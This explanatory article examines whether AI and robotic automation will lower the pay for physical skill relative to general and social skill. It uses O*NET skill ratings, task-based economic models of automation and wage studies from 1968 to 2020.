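# Will AI-driven automation lower the value of physical skills relative to general and social skills?

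## The claim and the three kinds of skill

Economists call the extra pay that goes with having more of a skill, other things equal, the *return* to that skill, or its price. Returns differ between skills and change over time. A common forecast is that as artificial intelligence (AI) and robots take over physical work, the returns to strength, dexterity and craft will fall, and the returns to reasoning and dealing with people will rise.

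That forecast covers two technologies. Software AI works on text, images, code and data through a computer; large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example. A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without moment-to-moment human control, so self-driving vehicles count as robots. Software AI mostly affects desk work, while robots affect physical work. A robot that lifts boxes competes with a warehouse worker's strength, whereas a program that drafts tax returns competes with an accountant's reasoning and, if anything, improves the warehouse worker's relative position. Automation therefore pushes the relative value of physical skill in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger and which comes first.

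### What counts as each kind of skill

Physical skill is the ability to work with the body, including strength, stamina, dexterity, coordination and manual craft. It is called "manual" or "motor" skill in many studies. General skill is the reasoning, literacy, numeracy and problem solving that help in many occupations, and is called "cognitive" or "analytical" skill in much of the literature. Social skill is the ability to cooperate with, persuade, care for, negotiate with and lead other people.

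Much American research measures all of these with O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation. *Why do some jobs pay better than others?*, a brief from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, explains its vocabulary. "Skills" are capabilities that people develop, such as critical thinking. "Abilities" are more permanent talents, such as stamina. "Work activities" are groups of similar tasks, where a task is one unit of work within a job, such as inspecting wiring. Expert analysts and surveyed workers rate each item's importance to an occupation on a five-point scale and its complexity on a seven-point scale. The public website, O*NET OnLine, converts the importance ratings to a 0–100 scale.

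Roofing is one of the most physical jobs. All the roofers in O*NET's survey work at heights every day, and 81 per cent use their hands continually or almost continually. In O*NET OnLine's *Roofers*, balance has the highest score of any ability (78), followed by flexibility and trunk strength (both 72). But the work activity with the highest score is inspecting equipment, structures and materials (87), ahead of general physical activity (79). Coordination with other people scores 69, higher than it does for accountants.

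Accounting is the clearer example of a job that relies on general skills. O*NET OnLine's *Accountants and Auditors* scores reading comprehension at 72, deductive reasoning at 69, and both stamina and static strength (the force to lift, push or carry) at zero. Speaking and active listening also score 69, so the job requires social skills too. According to *Accountants and auditors*, a fact sheet from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), 91.4 per cent of these jobs required a bachelor's degree.

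Social skills rank highest for child, family and school social workers. O*NET OnLine's *Child, Family, and School Social Workers* describes a job of arranging adoptions, finding foster homes and dealing with truancy. Virginia Career VIEW's *Child, Family, and School Social Workers*, a page in a state career guide, rates active listening at 97, speaking at 87.5, and both critical thinking and social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and why) at 78.

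Many occupations mix all three kinds of skill. The table compares two such occupations, electrician (O\*NET OnLine profile) and nurse (O\*NET OnLine, *Registered Nurses*), with roofer and accountant.

| Importance, 0 to 100 | Roofers | Electricians | Nurses | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static strength | 60 | 44 | 50 | 0 |
| Manual dexterity | 69 | 56 | 53 | 3 |
| Finger dexterity | 56 | 69 | 53 | 3 |
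| Deductive reasoning | 53 | 72 | 78 | 69 |
| Reading comprehension | 41 | 53 | 72 | 72 |
| Social perceptiveness | 38 | 47 | 78 | 53 |
| Median annual pay | $55,440 (2025) | $63,190 (2025) | $93,600 (2024) | $81,680 (2024) |

An electrician needs slightly more deductive reasoning than an accountant, and a nurse needs nearly as much strength as a roofer. Employers pay a single wage for all the skills a job requires, so economists have to infer how much of a nurse's wage pays for strength.

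### Strength, dexterity and craft

Physical skill can be divided into strength, dexterity and craft. In *Skills savvy* (2026), Amy Hopson and Audrey Watson of the Bureau of Labor Statistics condense O*NET's ratings into 17 skills, each scored from 1 to 5. The three physical ones are strength and stamina, fine motor skill, and mechanical skill, which correspond fairly well to that division. Averaged over all US jobs in 2024, fine motor skill scored 2.45, strength and stamina 2.21, and mechanical skill 1.85, compared with 3.46 for interpersonal skill and 3.05 for critical and analytical thinking.

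Scores for mechanical skill, strength and fine motor skill all peak in occupations that require a vocational award or an associate's degree. Mechanical skill averages 2.31 in these occupations, compared with 1.95 in those that people can enter with a high-school education or less and 1.52 in those that require a bachelor's degree. Craft in particular takes training, which will matter for its price.

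Economists also divide physical work by how predictable it is. Routine manual work follows fixed steps, as on an assembly line. Non-routine manual work has to adapt to each situation, as in repair, plumbing or cleaning a home. Non-routine work can still be repetitive. Among roofers, 73 per cent make repetitive motions continually or almost continually, but they also cut each strip of material to fit the angles of the walls and vents, and 92 per cent describe the job as not at all automated.

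The division comes from research on computerisation. *Task reallocation* (Scotese, 2022) sets out the standard framework, in which workers or machines can do routine tasks, while workers keep the advantage in non-routine ones. The boundary between the two depends on the machines available. If a robot could adapt to an unfamiliar roof, roofing would lose its protection even if the work stayed the same. O*NET has no single rating for "routine", so researchers assemble one from items such as the degree of automation, the importance of repeating the same task and whether equipment sets the pace.

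### Three statements in one forecast

The forecast bundles three statements, any of which can be true or false independently of the others:

1. The return to physical skill falls relative to the returns to general and social skill.
2. AI and robots are the cause.
3. The returns to general and social skill rise.

Suppose one step up a scale of physical skill adds 10 per cent to a worker's pay, and one step up a scale of general skill adds 20 per cent. Software AI then learns to do a good deal of desk work, and the two figures drop to 8 and 12 per cent. General skill has lost more than physical skill, so physical skill has gained in relative value. The forecast would be wrong in this case, even though physical skill adds less to pay than before.

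The return to physical skill could also fall for reasons unrelated to robots. Firms may move factory work abroad, or fewer young people may go to university, which would make graduates scarcer and raise their pay. The returns to general and social skill can also move differently, since a program that reasons at low cost is not necessarily good at calming a frightened patient. A return is also different from a wage. In a growing economy, a roofer's pay can rise every year while the return to roofing skills falls, because everyone else's pay rises faster.

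### Two ways to measure a return

The cheaper method works with occupations. A researcher takes a large wage survey, attaches to each worker the O*NET scores of that worker's occupation, and estimates an equation of this form:

log wage = a + b₁ × physical score + b₂ × general score + b₃ × social score + other factors

The coefficient b₁ is the return to physical skill. If b₁ is 0.05, jobs one point higher on the physical scale pay about 5 per cent more than jobs with the same general and social scores. Comparing estimates of b₁ from two periods shows how the return changed.

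Skill scores depend a good deal on which ratings go into them. Scotese notes that researchers commonly pick a handful of ratings by hand, and that these may not capture the task in question. Her alternative sorts 162 O*NET ratings into six broad groups and builds the measures from the data using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds ratings which rise and fall together across occupations. The ratings can also be out of date. For roofers' helpers, My Next Move's *Data sources for Helpers--Roofers* shows that the O*NET 30.2 database still contained analysts' ability ratings from 2008 and skill ratings from 2010. If machinery had since taken over the heavy lifting in that job, the scores would not reflect it.

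A deeper problem is that the scores describe jobs, and the workers in each job change over time. In the invented example below, each of six workers has the same pay in both years. The two best-paid installers, who also have strong general skills, move to office work after the first year.

| Worker | Hourly pay, both years | Job in year 1 | Job in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $32 | Installer | Clerk |
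| Ben | $28 | Installer | Clerk |
| Cal | $20 | Installer | Installer |
| Dee | $20 | Installer | Installer |
| Eve | $25 | Clerk | Clerk |
| Finn | $25 | Clerk | Clerk |
| *Average, installers* | | *$25* | *$20* |
| *Average, clerks* | | *$25* | *$27.50* |

Installing is the physical job, so a regression on occupational scores would estimate the return to physical skill at zero in the first year and well below zero in the second, even though no employer has cut anyone's pay. Economists call this a composition effect, meaning a change in an occupation's average pay that comes from who works in it. The effect can also raise the average. If Cal and Dee had lost their jobs while Ann and Ben stayed, the installers' average would have risen to $30, and the layoffs would have looked like rapid pay growth.

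People sort themselves in roughly this way. Scotese used a survey that has followed one generation of Americans since 1979 to study people who left occupations heavy in routine tasks. Between 17 and 23 per cent of those without a four-year degree moved into non-routine physical work, depending on the kind of routine work they had left, compared with only about 5 per cent of graduates. Roughly half of the non-graduates moved into jobs heavy in abstract tasks, which are neither physical nor routine. That is a larger share than earlier researchers had supposed.

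The other method follows workers whose own skills have been tested. The same 1979 survey tested its participants in arithmetic and reading when they were young, so researchers can relate each person's later pay to their own score. Ann's score stays the same when she moves to the office, so the composition effect in the table disappears. A related approach compares each worker's pay before and after a change of occupation. Using this approach, Scotese found that non-graduates who left routine work for general physical work tended to lose pay, while most moves into abstract work came with gains.

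This second method has weaknesses too. Its surveys usually test reasoning and seldom test strength or dexterity, so they best measure the skills predicted to gain value. People also choose when to change jobs, so those who do are not a random sample. One generation does not represent the whole workforce either. Scotese reports that designing technology drew in many graduates nationally but hardly any extra from the 1979 group, perhaps because its members had settled on their education before demand changed. A finding is much more reliable when both methods support it.

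### What physically demanding jobs pay now

Older figures link physical skill to lower earnings. In an Econlib post (2011), the economist Arnold Kling discussed a calculation in which moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of physical skill lowered earnings by $13,600, while the same move raised them by more than $25,000 for analytical skill and by nearly $35,000 for social skill. Kling objected that these were correlations calculated separately for each skill. Jobs that require more lifting tend to require less analysis, so the physical figure may only reflect a lack of general skill. He hoped that a regression including all three skills would show a positive return to physical skill.

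Current data give only a partial answer. Equitable Growth regressed wages from 2020 to 2024 on all of O*NET's skills, abilities and work activities together. Trunk strength and explosive strength (short bursts of force, as in jumping or throwing) were among the abilities with the most negative links to pay, while two measures of flexibility (the ability to bend, stretch and reach) were among the most positive. These signs can change, since strength had a positive link in the mid-2000s. They are also hard to interpret because dozens of the ratings overlap, so their separate effects are difficult to isolate. Mathematics, for example, has a negative coefficient in the same regression, presumably because decision making and critical thinking already capture its value. Job content as a whole explains only about 31 per cent of the variation in wages.

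All the occupations that Hopson and Watson list as highest in critical and analytical thinking, except legislators, had average pay above the US mean of $67,920 a year. Of the 15 highest in mechanical skill, eleven paid less than the mean, and a twelfth, millwrights, paid only $720 more.

Physically demanding jobs pay less on average than others. The "premium for physical skill", or the return to physical skill, refers to relative pay, so it can be negative. If jobs heavy in physical work paid 15 per cent less than comparable jobs last year and pay 10 per cent less this year, the return has risen but is still below zero. A negative return does not mean that being strong lowers anyone's wage. It is more likely to arise because many people can lift and carry, so employers need not pay much extra for it, and because people with few other qualifications end up in jobs that require little else.

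Skilled trades are the exception. Ship engineers averaged $105,600 and elevator installers and repairers $104,860, far above the mean, and aircraft mechanics earned $80,780. Scarcity probably explains much of this. Most electricians learn through an apprenticeship and most states require them to hold a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Equitable Growth found licences and certificates more common in occupations that pay more than their content predicts. Union membership showed no such pattern. But the electrician in the table above also reasons as much as the accountant does, and a comparison of occupations at one point in time cannot show how much of a tradesman's pay comes from physical skill, how much from diagnosing problems, and how much from holding a licence.

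Care work is the opposite exception, since it depends on social skill but pays poorly. *Revisiting occupational segregation and the valuation of women's work* (2026), a working paper of the International Labour Organization, uses US survey data from 1972 to 2024 and finds that occupations with a larger share of women still pay significantly less. Interpersonal skill is the top requirement for home health and personal care aides, the largest US occupation with 4.3 million workers. An occupational regression that ignores the share of women in each job will therefore tend to understate what social skill earns.

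## Economic theory: when a machine lowers the price of a skill

Comparing occupations gives the price of physical skill today. To work out how a machine would change that price, most economists start from the task model, which also separates routine from non-routine work. In this model, a firm makes its product by completing a set of tasks, and it gives each task to workers or machines, whichever do it more cheaply. Automation happens when machines become cheaper than workers for a task that people used to do.

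*Automation*, Restrepo's (2023) review of the field, describes two opposing effects on workers. The displacement effect is that people who did the task lose that work. The productivity effect is that production becomes cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do. Pay rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

### How demand decides the direction

Suppose a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each parcel, four fetching the goods and six packing them. Each parcel costs $5 in wages. If a robot takes over the fetching, each parcel needs six minutes of a worker's time, and the warehouse needs 40 per cent fewer hours to ship the same number of parcels. But a parcel now costs $3 in wages plus whatever the robot costs, and if the warehouse passes the saving on, customers will order more parcels, all of which need packing.

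The increase in orders depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. The table shows how the hours of work the warehouse wants change, at an unchanged wage, with a poor, a decent and a very cheap robot.

| Robot's cost per parcel | New price per parcel | Hours wanted, elasticity 0.5 | Hours wanted, elasticity 1 | Hours wanted, elasticity 3 |
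|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $4.90 | −39% | −39% | −36% |
| $1.00 | $4.00 | −33% | −25% | +17% |
| $0.20 | $3.20 | −25% | −6% | +129% |

With an elasticity of 1 or less, demand for the workers falls however cheap the robot becomes. With an elasticity of 3, demand for them can rise, but only if the robot saves a good deal of money. The $1.90 robot replaces as much work as the 20-cent one but saves customers almost nothing. *Automation and New Tasks* calls such machines "so-so technologies" and argues that they threaten pay more than highly productive ones do. The first robots to undercut human workers may well be so-so, since a machine usually enters the market when it is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

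Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, derive a general version of this arithmetic:

total pay in an occupation is proportional to (1 − α) × p^(1−λ)

Here α is the machines' share of costs, p is the price of what the occupation produces, and λ is the elasticity of demand. For the $1 robot, α is 0.25 and the price falls to 0.8 of its old level, so an elasticity of 3 gives 0.75 × 0.8^(−2), or 1.17, the 17 per cent rise in the table. The full formula also includes the size of the economy. When automation makes the economy richer, people spend some of the gain on the work of occupations that have not been automated.

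Autor and Thompson make the strong assumption that the elasticity of demand is above 1 for every occupation. Cheaper tax preparation doesn't lead people to file more returns, but cheaper home repairs may lead them to order work they had put off. If demand for desk work were generally less elastic than demand for physical work, an equally good machine would lower the value of general skill more than that of physical skill.

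### Where displaced workers go

The table holds the wage fixed, but how far pay moves depends on what else the workers can do. If the warehouse needs 25 per cent fewer packing hours at the old wage, a rough estimate of the percentage fall in pay is 25 divided by the sum of two elasticities, one for how readily workers leave when pay falls and one for how readily firms hire when pay falls. If the hiring elasticity is 1 and the packers have nowhere else to go, giving a leaving elasticity of 0, their pay falls by about 25 per cent. If they leave readily, with an elasticity of 4, it falls by about 5 per cent.

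The packers who leave compete with people in other jobs, which spreads the loss. Autor and Thompson cite earlier estimates of these "ripples", in which workers displaced from routine jobs mostly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers. The ripples can also cross from desk work to manual work, which affects the relative value of physical skill. In Scotese's study, many non-graduates moved from routine jobs into non-routine physical ones. If software AI displaces clerks, some of them will probably look for work as cleaners, drivers or care aides, and physical skill would then gain less value than a count of automated tasks suggests.

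The need for training slows displaced workers' move into physical jobs. A former clerk can start cleaning offices within days, but becoming an electrician takes years. Workers who rely on strength and stamina would therefore face the new competition first. Retraining also limits long-run gains, because higher pay for electricians attracts apprentices, who eventually bring the pay back down.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

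So far the fetching and the packing could belong to different people. Most jobs do not divide so easily, because one person has to do several tasks, including some that he or she does badly. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build a model around this fact. Leaving out a random term, their wage equation is:

log wage = occupation term + sum over tasks of (task weight × log skill at that task)

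Each task's weight is the share of working time that the occupation gives to it, so the weights add up to 1. A log skill of 0 is a reference level of productivity, and a worker with a log skill of 0.6 gets through about 1.8 times as much. When a machine takes over a task, that task's weight drops to zero, and the worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks in proportion to their old weights.

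A hypothetical electrician spends 50 per cent of the working week on wiring, 20 per cent on customers and 30 per cent on paperwork, with log skills of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 in those tasks. The time-weighted sum of log skills is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.28. If software takes over the paperwork, the weights become 5/7 for wiring and 2/7 for customers, and the sum rises to about 0.49. With the occupation term unchanged, pay rises by 23 per cent. If a robot takes over the wiring instead, the weights become 0.4 for customers and 0.6 for paperwork, the sum falls to −0.04 and pay falls by 27 per cent.

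Now compare a colleague with the same job but a different mix of skills.

| Log skill at wiring, customers, paperwork | Sum today | Software takes the paperwork | Robot takes the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.49 (pay +23%) | −0.04 (pay −27%) |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.29 (pay −3%) | 0.44 (pay +13%) |

The colleague earns slightly more today, loses a little from the software and gains from the robot. In general, the change in the sum equals the weight of the lost task multiplied by the gap between the worker's average skill in the remaining tasks and their skill in the lost one, so a machine helps workers who were worse at the task it takes over than at the rest of their job.

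Few electricians are likely to resemble the colleague, though. People tend to choose occupations that suit their strengths, so a robot that wires houses would take over the task that drew most electricians to the trade. Some would leave, while people who are good with customers but clumsy with their hands could enter the trade and gain. The average pay of electricians might then hold steady or rise even though most of the original electricians were worse off, which is the composition effect again.

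Something like this has already happened to machinists. Freund and Mann note that computer-controlled tools moved their work from positioning cutting tools to programming and monitoring machines. These workers are still called machinists, but their job came to depend less on physical skill and more on general skill.

The example holds the occupation term fixed, but that term contains the displacement and productivity effects and can rise or fall. The 2025 model takes the price of each occupation's output as given, while a newer version, Freund and Mann (2026), lets it respond. If paperwork software lets every electrician take on more jobs but customers do not want more, the price of a visit falls. A drop of about 19 per cent in the part of pay that comes from the occupation term would cancel the first electrician's gain.

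The model also treats the bundle of tasks as fixed. If a robot did the wiring, a firm might hand the customers and the paperwork to its office staff and employ no electricians. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gain from AI depends on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do. An electrician who has to check the software's quote before a job and its invoice afterwards saves less time than one whose paperwork comes in a single stretch.

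### Easy tasks and expert tasks

In Freund and Mann's model, anyone can attempt any task, with better or worse results. Autor and Thompson instead rank tasks by the expertise they require, and workers can do only the tasks at or below their own level. The lowest-ranked are generic tasks that almost any adult can do without training, such as packing light boxes or greeting customers. Each worker in an occupation has to do every task that machines do not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

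If a machine takes over the easy tasks in an occupation, workers spend more time on the hard ones. They produce more, and people without the expertise still cannot compete with them, so pay rises. Employment does not rise, and it falls relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, less expert workers can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. There are now many more drivers, and they earn less.

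In the full model, machines move up the ranking from easier to harder tasks. An occupation's pay rises at every step until machines can do its hardest task, and then it drops at once to the pay for generic work. A tradesman's pay could therefore rise for years because of the same technology that eventually makes his training worthless.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured how much expertise a task requires from the wording of its official description, treating rare, specialised words such as "conduit" as signs of expertise. They then compared the government's task lists from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. About two-thirds of the lost tasks were routine, compared with one in six of the new ones.

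Two kinds of clerk show the split. Computers took over much of the work of both.

| | Accounting clerks, 1980 | Accounting clerks, 2018 | Inventory clerks, 1980 | Inventory clerks, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Automation took over accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left them the problem solving. Inventory clerks lost pricing and record checking, and were left mostly with counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Across all occupations, an increase in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade was associated with about 1.8 percentage points faster pay growth and about 5 points slower employment growth.

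To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. Relative pay later fell in occupations that the calculation predicted would lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. The prediction for employment held clearly only after they dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators. Dropping them is reasonable for a test of the model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks for people, but it means the employment result may not apply to jobs that a robot could do entirely.

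Autor and Thompson also could not reliably rule out a composition effect in the pay result. The word-based measure gives some odd results too, such as low scores for managers, whose task descriptions are vague.

Even so, the framework makes the forecast about physical skill more precise, because it separates craft from strength. Electricians are at the 75th percentile of measured expertise, while janitors are far below average. A robot that carries shingles up a ladder would take over an easy part of roofing, and the trade might then employ fewer people at higher pay. A robot that cuts and seals the material around a chimney would take over an expert part, and more people could then do the rest of the job for lower pay. Software can also take over expert tasks in physical work. If a phone can identify a wiring fault from a photograph, it removes part of the reasoning that keeps other people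 out of the electrician's trade.

Autor and Thompson simplify by ranking all expertise on a single scale, so in their model any accountant could do any less expert job, including roofing. Freund and Mann give each worker a separate skill level for each task, which is better for comparing physical, general and social skills. They use this approach to project that language models will lower the value of analytical skill and raise the value of social and non-routine manual skill.

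### What machines cannot do yet

In all of these models, workers can gain from machines while some valuable task remains theirs. Economists go further with the bottleneck argument that as machines make everything else cheap, whatever they cannot do becomes more valuable. Suppose a new kitchen costs $9,000, of which $6,000 pays for design and administration and $3,000 for fitting. Software then cuts the cost of design and administration to $600. If customers would still pay $9,000 and fitters are scarce, the fitters could in principle charge up to $8,400. In practice, their pay would still rise, but by less, because customers would keep part of the saving and the higher pay would attract more fitters.

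If software AI spreads while robots remain clumsy, physical work becomes the bottleneck and its price rises. If robots catch up but people still prefer to deal with people, social skill becomes the bottleneck. The economist David Deming argues that social skill lets colleagues divide work among themselves more easily, which is another reason to expect it to hold its value.

A skill that is hard to automate pays well only if it is also scarce among people. Autor and Thompson note that boxing light items is still at the edge of what machines can do, but it is generic work and pays little.

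Displaced workers also crowd into the tasks that remain. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks depend strongly on one another, the productivity and displacement effects cancel out exactly in the long run and wages stop growing. Wages keep growing when tasks can easily replace one another, because automation then stops before taking over every task. This is a problem for the bottleneck argument, which relies on tasks depending on one another. The problem is different in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), where people keep a job as long as it includes a core task that machines cannot do. As automation nears completion, total labour income and the number of such jobs shrink at the same rate, so average income per remaining job need not fall, but fewer and fewer people earn it.

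### When machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Physical work would require both computing power and energy, since the computers would also control machines. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Food production, energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary.

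Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of human workers would hold back an economy that could keep growing. People can still do such work alongside the machines, but they earn only what it would cost to replace them:

wage = output per unit of computing power × computing power needed to copy the worker

As a hypothetical example, if a unit of computing power produces $2 of output an hour and an hour of plumbing takes 25 units to copy, a plumber earns $50 an hour. A paralegal whose work takes 10 units earns $20. Under this rule, a skill's past wage and the time it took to learn no longer affect its pay. Physical skill would pay better than general skill if and only if it took more computing power to copy.

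Some supplementary work might stay entirely human, but it would earn less than this ceiling, or firms would automate it too. Restrepo treats the human touch of a therapist or nurse as something that raises the cost of copying their work, on the view that a tireless and highly expert machine could eventually make up for its absence. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works everywhere. Sport has value because the competitors are people, and no amount of computing power would substitute for that. If people also value care or teaching partly because a human provides it, pay for social skill could rise above the ceiling.

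In Restrepo's model, as computing power grows, labour's share of national income goes to zero but wages stay positive. The share shrinks because human brains would supply a tiny fraction of the economy's computing power. A brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion of them perform less than 10^28, whereas the economy's computing power might one day reach 10^54. Total wages still end up higher than they were before any automation. Restrepo reasons that workers could always withdraw together and produce as they used to, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a whole at least what they would earn that way, though particular groups can still lose.

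Thompson and colleagues find this argument much less reassuring for workers. It compares full automation with a world that has no automation, but workers today already benefit from machines that leave them the expert tasks. Moving from today's partial automation to full automation could therefore make them poorer. The argument also fails if people and machines compete for something scarce, such as land or minerals, as Restrepo partly concedes.

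The path to the limit matters as much as the limit, and it depends on what constrains automation. If the constraint is computing power, pay adjusts gradually as firms automate one task after another. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, workers whose skill no machine can copy earn a scarcity premium, then lose it suddenly when their last task is automated. Physical skills could earn such a premium if robots lag well behind software. Thompson and colleagues add that many tasks may stay cheaper for people to do long after machines can do them, in which case the premium would shrink slowly.

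## Wage records since the 1970s: pay for physical, general and social skills

In the models, the return to physical skill can rise or fall, depending on which tasks machines take over and how customers respond. Wage records show how it changed while computers and factory machines spread. The estimates below cover 1968 to 2020, which is too early to show how language models affect pay, and none of them separates AI from other technology.

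### Dexterity lost value, 1968 to 1990

The oldest records fit the forecast best. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Bacolod and Blum (2005) matched American workers' pay from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, to job ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the handbook that O*NET later replaced. They built a cognitive score from seven ratings, such as reasoning and verbal aptitude, and a motor score from nine, such as finger dexterity and the complexity of work with machines. Strength and dealing with people each had a single rating. They then estimated an occupational wage equation for each year, relating pay to these scores.

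In 1970, a job that scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive skill paid 5.2 per cent more. One standard deviation is about the difference between a carpenter's or car mechanic's score and a draftsperson's. The premium rose to 9 per cent in 1975, 13.5 per cent in 1985 and 16 per cent in 1990. A job that scored one standard deviation higher on motor skill paid 8 per cent more in 1970 but only 5 per cent more in 1990.

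Bacolod and Blum summarise this as a fourfold rise in the price of cognitive skill and a 30 per cent fall in the price of motor skill. Those figures are in dollars, so they also reflect changes in the average wage. In percentage terms, a 1 per cent higher cognitive score brought 0.30 per cent more pay around 1969 and 1.6 per cent more around 1989, while the figure for motor skill fell from 0.85 to 0.55. Cognitive skill gained value on both measures, though by different amounts.

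With other skills held constant, employers paid nothing extra for strength at either the start or the end of the period. The wage premium for precise work with hands and tools, which takes longer to learn, did fall. This affected people without degrees, because motor skill had no significant premium among college graduates. The premium was about 70 per cent higher among workers who had not finished high school than among high-school graduates, and it declined at roughly the same rate in both groups.

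The motor score measures more than blue-collar craft, since physicians and veterinarians are among the ten highest-scoring occupations, along with machinists, toolmakers and mechanics. The skill ratings were also updated infrequently, and the 1991 edition of the handbook revised only 2,453 of its 12,742 occupations. Bacolod and Blum repeated the analysis on occupations whose ratings had not changed and got similar results. Some of the fall in the price of motor skill could still reflect a change in who held manual jobs, if the most skilled craftsmen moved into office work during these decades.

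These price changes affected men and women differently, because men worked more in jobs that relied on motor skill and women were moving into jobs that relied on cognitive skill. Female graduates' jobs were 7 per cent less cognitive than male graduates' jobs in 1970, but 1 per cent more cognitive by 1980. Bacolod and Blum attribute about 90 per cent of the narrowing of the gender pay gap in the 1980s to the changes in skill prices. That share may be too high. They mention Mulligan and Rubinstein's argument that the gap did not really close, because the women who chose to work in the later years differed from those who had worked earlier.

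### Physical jobs fell behind, but skilled hands did not

More recent evidence on occupations points the same way. *Identifying the Multiple Skills in Skill-Biased Technical Change* (Benzell, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) uses factor analysis to derive eight scales from 142 O*NET ratings. The physical scale covers strength, stamina and manual dexterity. A separate technical scale covers installation, repair and troubleshooting, which is closer to craft. The paper compares median hourly pay in 2006 and 2016 across 537 occupations in 88 industries.

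Over that decade, real pay in an occupation with average scores rose by about 49 cents an hour. For each point on the physical scale, it rose 23 cents less. Stonemasons score four points higher than lawyers on that scale, so this difference alone would have reduced their pay growth by about 94 cents an hour relative to lawyers. Technical skill made almost no difference. When Benzell and colleagues compared occupations within the same industry, the physical penalty shrank to about 12 cents, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the penalty may therefore reflect industries in which everyone's pay did badly.

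They also divided occupations by how much workers used computers. Each point of physical intensity lowered pay by 38 cents an hour in occupations with heavier computer use and raised it by 32 cents in the others. Benzell and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation by robots, but they measured computer use, not robot use. The result suggests that physical work lost value mainly where computers were already part of the job.

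The results differ when studies follow workers instead of occupations. Roys and Taber (2019), in *Skill Prices, Occupations, and Changes in the Wage Structure*, studied American men who had not gone to college, whose median real pay fell by about 11 per cent between 1979 and 2017. They used O*NET, the Current Population Survey and two surveys that follow the same people over time, one begun in 1979 and the other in 1997. With these data they estimated a model in which each man has some amount of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, learns on the job and cannot always find the work he wants.

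In 1979, men in the top third for manual skill when they started work earned over 40 per cent more than men in the bottom third. The gap was about 30 per cent for cognitive skill and only 2 per cent for interpersonal skill. By the end of the period, the manual gap had grown to about 50 per cent. The cognitive gap had shrunk slowly since 1990, while the interpersonal gap had kept growing. Manual skill remained the most valuable of the three for these men, and its value rose after 2000, although the forecast implies it should have fallen.

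Manual skill also made these men more likely to have a job. Raising a man's manual skill by one standard deviation before he entered the labour market would have raised his chance of having a job by about 6 percentage points in 1979 and 11 points in 2017. The same improvement in interpersonal skill would have added almost nothing in 1979 and less than 3 points in 2017.

The gains were uneven. The table shows roughly how much more a man would have earned if he had started work with one standard deviation more of a skill, depending on the skills he already had.

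| Skills at the start of working life | More manual skill, 1979 | More manual skill, 2017 | More cognitive skill, 1979 | More cognitive skill, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low in all three | 15% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| High manual, low in the others | 19% | 34% | 9% | 7% |
| Low manual, high in the others | 16% | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| High in all three | 20% | 29% | 12% | 17% |

Extra manual skill became far more valuable to men who were already good with their hands, but slightly less valuable to men who were weak in all skills. This fits the distinction between craft and generic physical work. Roys and Taber suggest that machines replaced many factory workers, and that the most talented of those who remained now operate the machines and need more skill than before.

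These findings are compatible with those of Bacolod and Blum and of Benzell and colleagues, because pay for physical jobs can fall relative to other jobs while the reward for skill within them rises. Suppose bricklayers' average pay falls 10 per cent behind that of office workers, while the best bricklayers go from earning 10 per cent more than the average bricklayer to earning 30 per cent more. A comparison of occupations would show physical work losing value, but a study that followed men who were never likely to work in offices would show physical skill gaining value. The second result matters more to a young man deciding whether to train as an electrician or stay a labourer.

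The larger return depends on the model, however. Roys and Taber explain that the data alone cannot separate a change in the price of a skill from a change in how much of it each generation has. If generations and age groups can differ in any way, some distribution of skills will fit any set of prices. Every long-run estimate therefore needs an assumption about what stayed the same. Roys and Taber assume that young men of different generations started out equally skilled, after adjusting for how many went to college. If later generations left school with less practice using tools, for example, the model's estimate of the price of manual skill would be wrong.

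### Why pay held up in shrinking jobs

Among the men in Roys and Taber's study, the share working as machine operators fell from 17.3 per cent in 1979 to 8.0 per cent in 2017. The share in service jobs rose from 8.3 to 14.0 per cent, and the share without work rose from 18.2 to 25.4 per cent. The shares in construction and transport hardly changed. Operators' relative pay fell little, although a simple account of supply and demand would imply a steep fall. Clerical workers' pay dropped a good deal even though their numbers grew.

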